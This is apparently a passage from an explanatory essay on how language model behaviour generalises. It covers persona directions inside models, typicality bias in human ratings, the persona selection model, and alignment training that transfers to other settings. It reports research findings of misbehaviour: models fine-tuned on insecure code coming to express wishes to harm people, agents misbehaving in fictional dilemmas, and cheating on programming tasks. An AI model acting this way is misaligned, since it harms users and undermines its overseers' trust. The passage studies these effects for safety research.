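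The default a model returns to may therefore depend on what is unfamiliar. The model seems to use a fallback from fine-tuning when a question has a familiar form but asks for unknown facts. If the situation itself is unlike anything in post-training, the model may rely on expectations from pretraining instead. Neither study varied both kinds of unfamiliarity, so this is only a plausible way to fit their results together.

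### Locating the default persona

Researchers have also looked for the default inside the network. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and located the helpful assistant that each model plays by default. They did so in four steps:

1. Have the model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or an oracle.
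2. Keep the responses in which it took on the role, and average the network's internal numbers over them to get one list per role.
3. Get a similar list for the model's ordinary responses, with no role.
4. Subtract the average of the role lists from the ordinary one.

If *m*₀ is the ordinary list and *m*ᵢ the list for role *i*, the result is

*A* = *m*₀ − (1/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ.

This is a direction in the network's internal space, and how far a response lies along it shows how close the model is to its default persona.

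Any two sets of responses would give some direction, so the researchers also looked for the main way the roles differed from one another, leaving out the ordinary responses. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to roles such as reviewer and analyst. The default persona lay almost at the end of this scale, but nearer the middle on the other main differences between roles. The distinction between the assistant and other characters therefore seems to be a major one in these models.

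Much of this was present before post-training. In Gemma 2, the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the pretrained and post-trained versions. When the researchers pushed pretrained models along the axis, the models wrote more often as therapists or consultants and less often about religious purposes. The assistant seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining, so it is harder to tell whether a given default comes from pretraining or later training.

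The researchers then had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. The pattern held with each of the three language models that played the user.

The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis, which suggests a more immediate change than the researchers' word "drift" implies. The message accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near its default. It moved away when users confided in it, pressed it to describe its own experience or asked for a particular literary voice.

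Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. If such conversations were rare in post-training, this fits the prediction that behaviour weakens in unusual conditions, but the study did not count them. The conclusion fits poorly with the idea that unfamiliar input always brings out the assistant persona.

### Why people's ratings favour the usual answer

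Post-training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and it traces this to post-training. In some cases the favoured option was over a million times as probable as an alternative, so sampling more randomly would hardly help.

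One possible cause is the ratings that developers use. In a common method, people compare or score a model's responses, and training then steers the model towards responses that would score well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward for response *y* to prompt *x* as

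*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*x*, *y*) + α log π₀(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*),

where *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ is how good the response really is, π₀(*y* | *x*) is its probability under a pretrained model, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, people give more typical responses higher scores than they deserve.

To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public data set. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

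These figures may overstate the bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in how clear or complete they are, and the clearer one may also be more typical. Some of the measured bias could then be a sound judgement of quality.

Even a small bias can have a large effect, because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy under the formula is

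π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*)^γ exp(*r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*x*, *y*) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their original probabilities to the power γ. Suppose a pretrained model has three equally good jokes about coffee:

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained model (γ = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
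| Mild sharpening (γ = 2) | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Strong sharpening (γ = 7) | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

A weaker penalty makes γ larger and leaves the model freer to follow people's ratings. When the penalty is weak enough, the model tells the first joke almost every time, even if no rater dislikes the other two.

The researchers suggest asking for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of one response. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by their measure. Much of the gain may come from asking for a list, though. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, just asking for many answers.

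Typicality bias explains why a mild preference becomes a strong one, but it can't easily explain a preference that the pretrained model lacked. The stories about Elias and the lighthouse may therefore have another cause, such as particular examples in post-training.

Models that are kept from giving their favourite answers may start to favour others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. Banning the most overused names led the models to overuse new ones, many of them invented, and letting the models reason first made no difference. The chance that two characters had the same name fell from 7.3% to 0.4% when the model proposed several sets of names and then chose among them using a count of the names already in use.

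### Training as the choice of a character

So far, behaviour has mostly looked local, with different responses in different settings. A rival view predicts that training should have broad effects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then picks out and refines one of these characters, the assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about who the assistant is:

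*P*(character | example) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(response | prompt, character).

Suppose a model initially treats the assistant as 49 times as likely to be conscientious as malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a conscientious one to put a security flaw into code without being asked. One example of such code makes the two characters about equally likely, and a second makes the malicious one about 50 times as likely as the conscientious one. The model should then behave maliciously in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

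Learned behaviour does show something like this pattern. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code began to express wishes to harm people. Marks and colleagues point out that models did not turn broadly malicious when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code. A conscientious programmer might also write insecure code on request, so doing so is little evidence of character. The difference would be hard to explain by the similarity of the code alone.

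Good behaviour can also spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained for the same amount on the usual data alone, it did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built for other purposes, by 9.1 points on average. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

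In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on programming tasks. This is strong evidence that training in one area can help in another. But on new conversations of the kind used in the main experiment, the score rose by 20 points, about twice the average gain elsewhere. The tests use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but transfer can evidently be broad and still weaken as tests become less similar to the training data.

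Kutasov and colleagues found that the content of the training examples can matter more than their format. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved as an agent in fictional dilemmas.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also discusses its values | 29 million | about 3% |
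| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools to act with. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader behavioural assessment. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour was 19%.

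Format still mattered in another experiment, where adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents, even though the tools were no help with the requests. The training apparently had to include some sign that it applied to situations with tools.

A model's earlier training can also determine how it generalises from later examples. Anthropic trained models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models generalised differently from these examples to art, transport and political opinions, each in line with the documents it was trained on.

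Advice about dilemmas carried over to agents while sarcasm mostly did not. This may be because the sarcastic models were far smaller and their training was more about style than about reasons for acting. In Marks and colleagues' theory, a model can produce a range of characters and the context affects which one appears, so the assistant need not act the same way in every setting. A sarcastic person might write ordinary emails at work, and characters that faded in new settings likewise do not refute the theory. But this flexibility makes the theory hard to test unless researchers state in advance how a given character would behave in the new setting.

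### Where the analogy with viewpoint fails

A kettle is still a kettle when someone turns it over, but the right action may change with the situation, so behaviour should not always be invariant. Someone who enjoys a sarcastic chatbot may not want it to be sarcastic in an email to their landlord. Some of the drop in the email experiment could be good judgement, and a model that stayed fully in character might be worse. A model that moves away from its usual manner to comfort someone may also be responding well or badly, and this cannot be judged from its position on an internal axis alone.

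Other dispositions, such as honesty, should hold almost everywhere, whether the model is chatting or sending emails. A test of transfer therefore needs a standard for the right behaviour in each new situation. In CoinRun, the standard is whether the agent reaches the coin. The classifier in the email experiment measured only whether the character was recognisable.

Distance is also harder to define. Researchers can say that two views of a kettle are 40 degrees apart, but they have no agreed scale for how far a chat about a friend's dilemma is from a task in which an agent has access to a company's files. The advice chats were further from Kutasov's test in format than the artificial dilemmas were, but they may have been closer in the reasoning involved. Unless researchers choose the measure beforehand, they can explain almost any result by calling the successful training data "near".

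A language model can learn about a behaviour from a description of it. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. An image classifier that learns only from labelled pictures has no such way to learn that kettles can be upside down.
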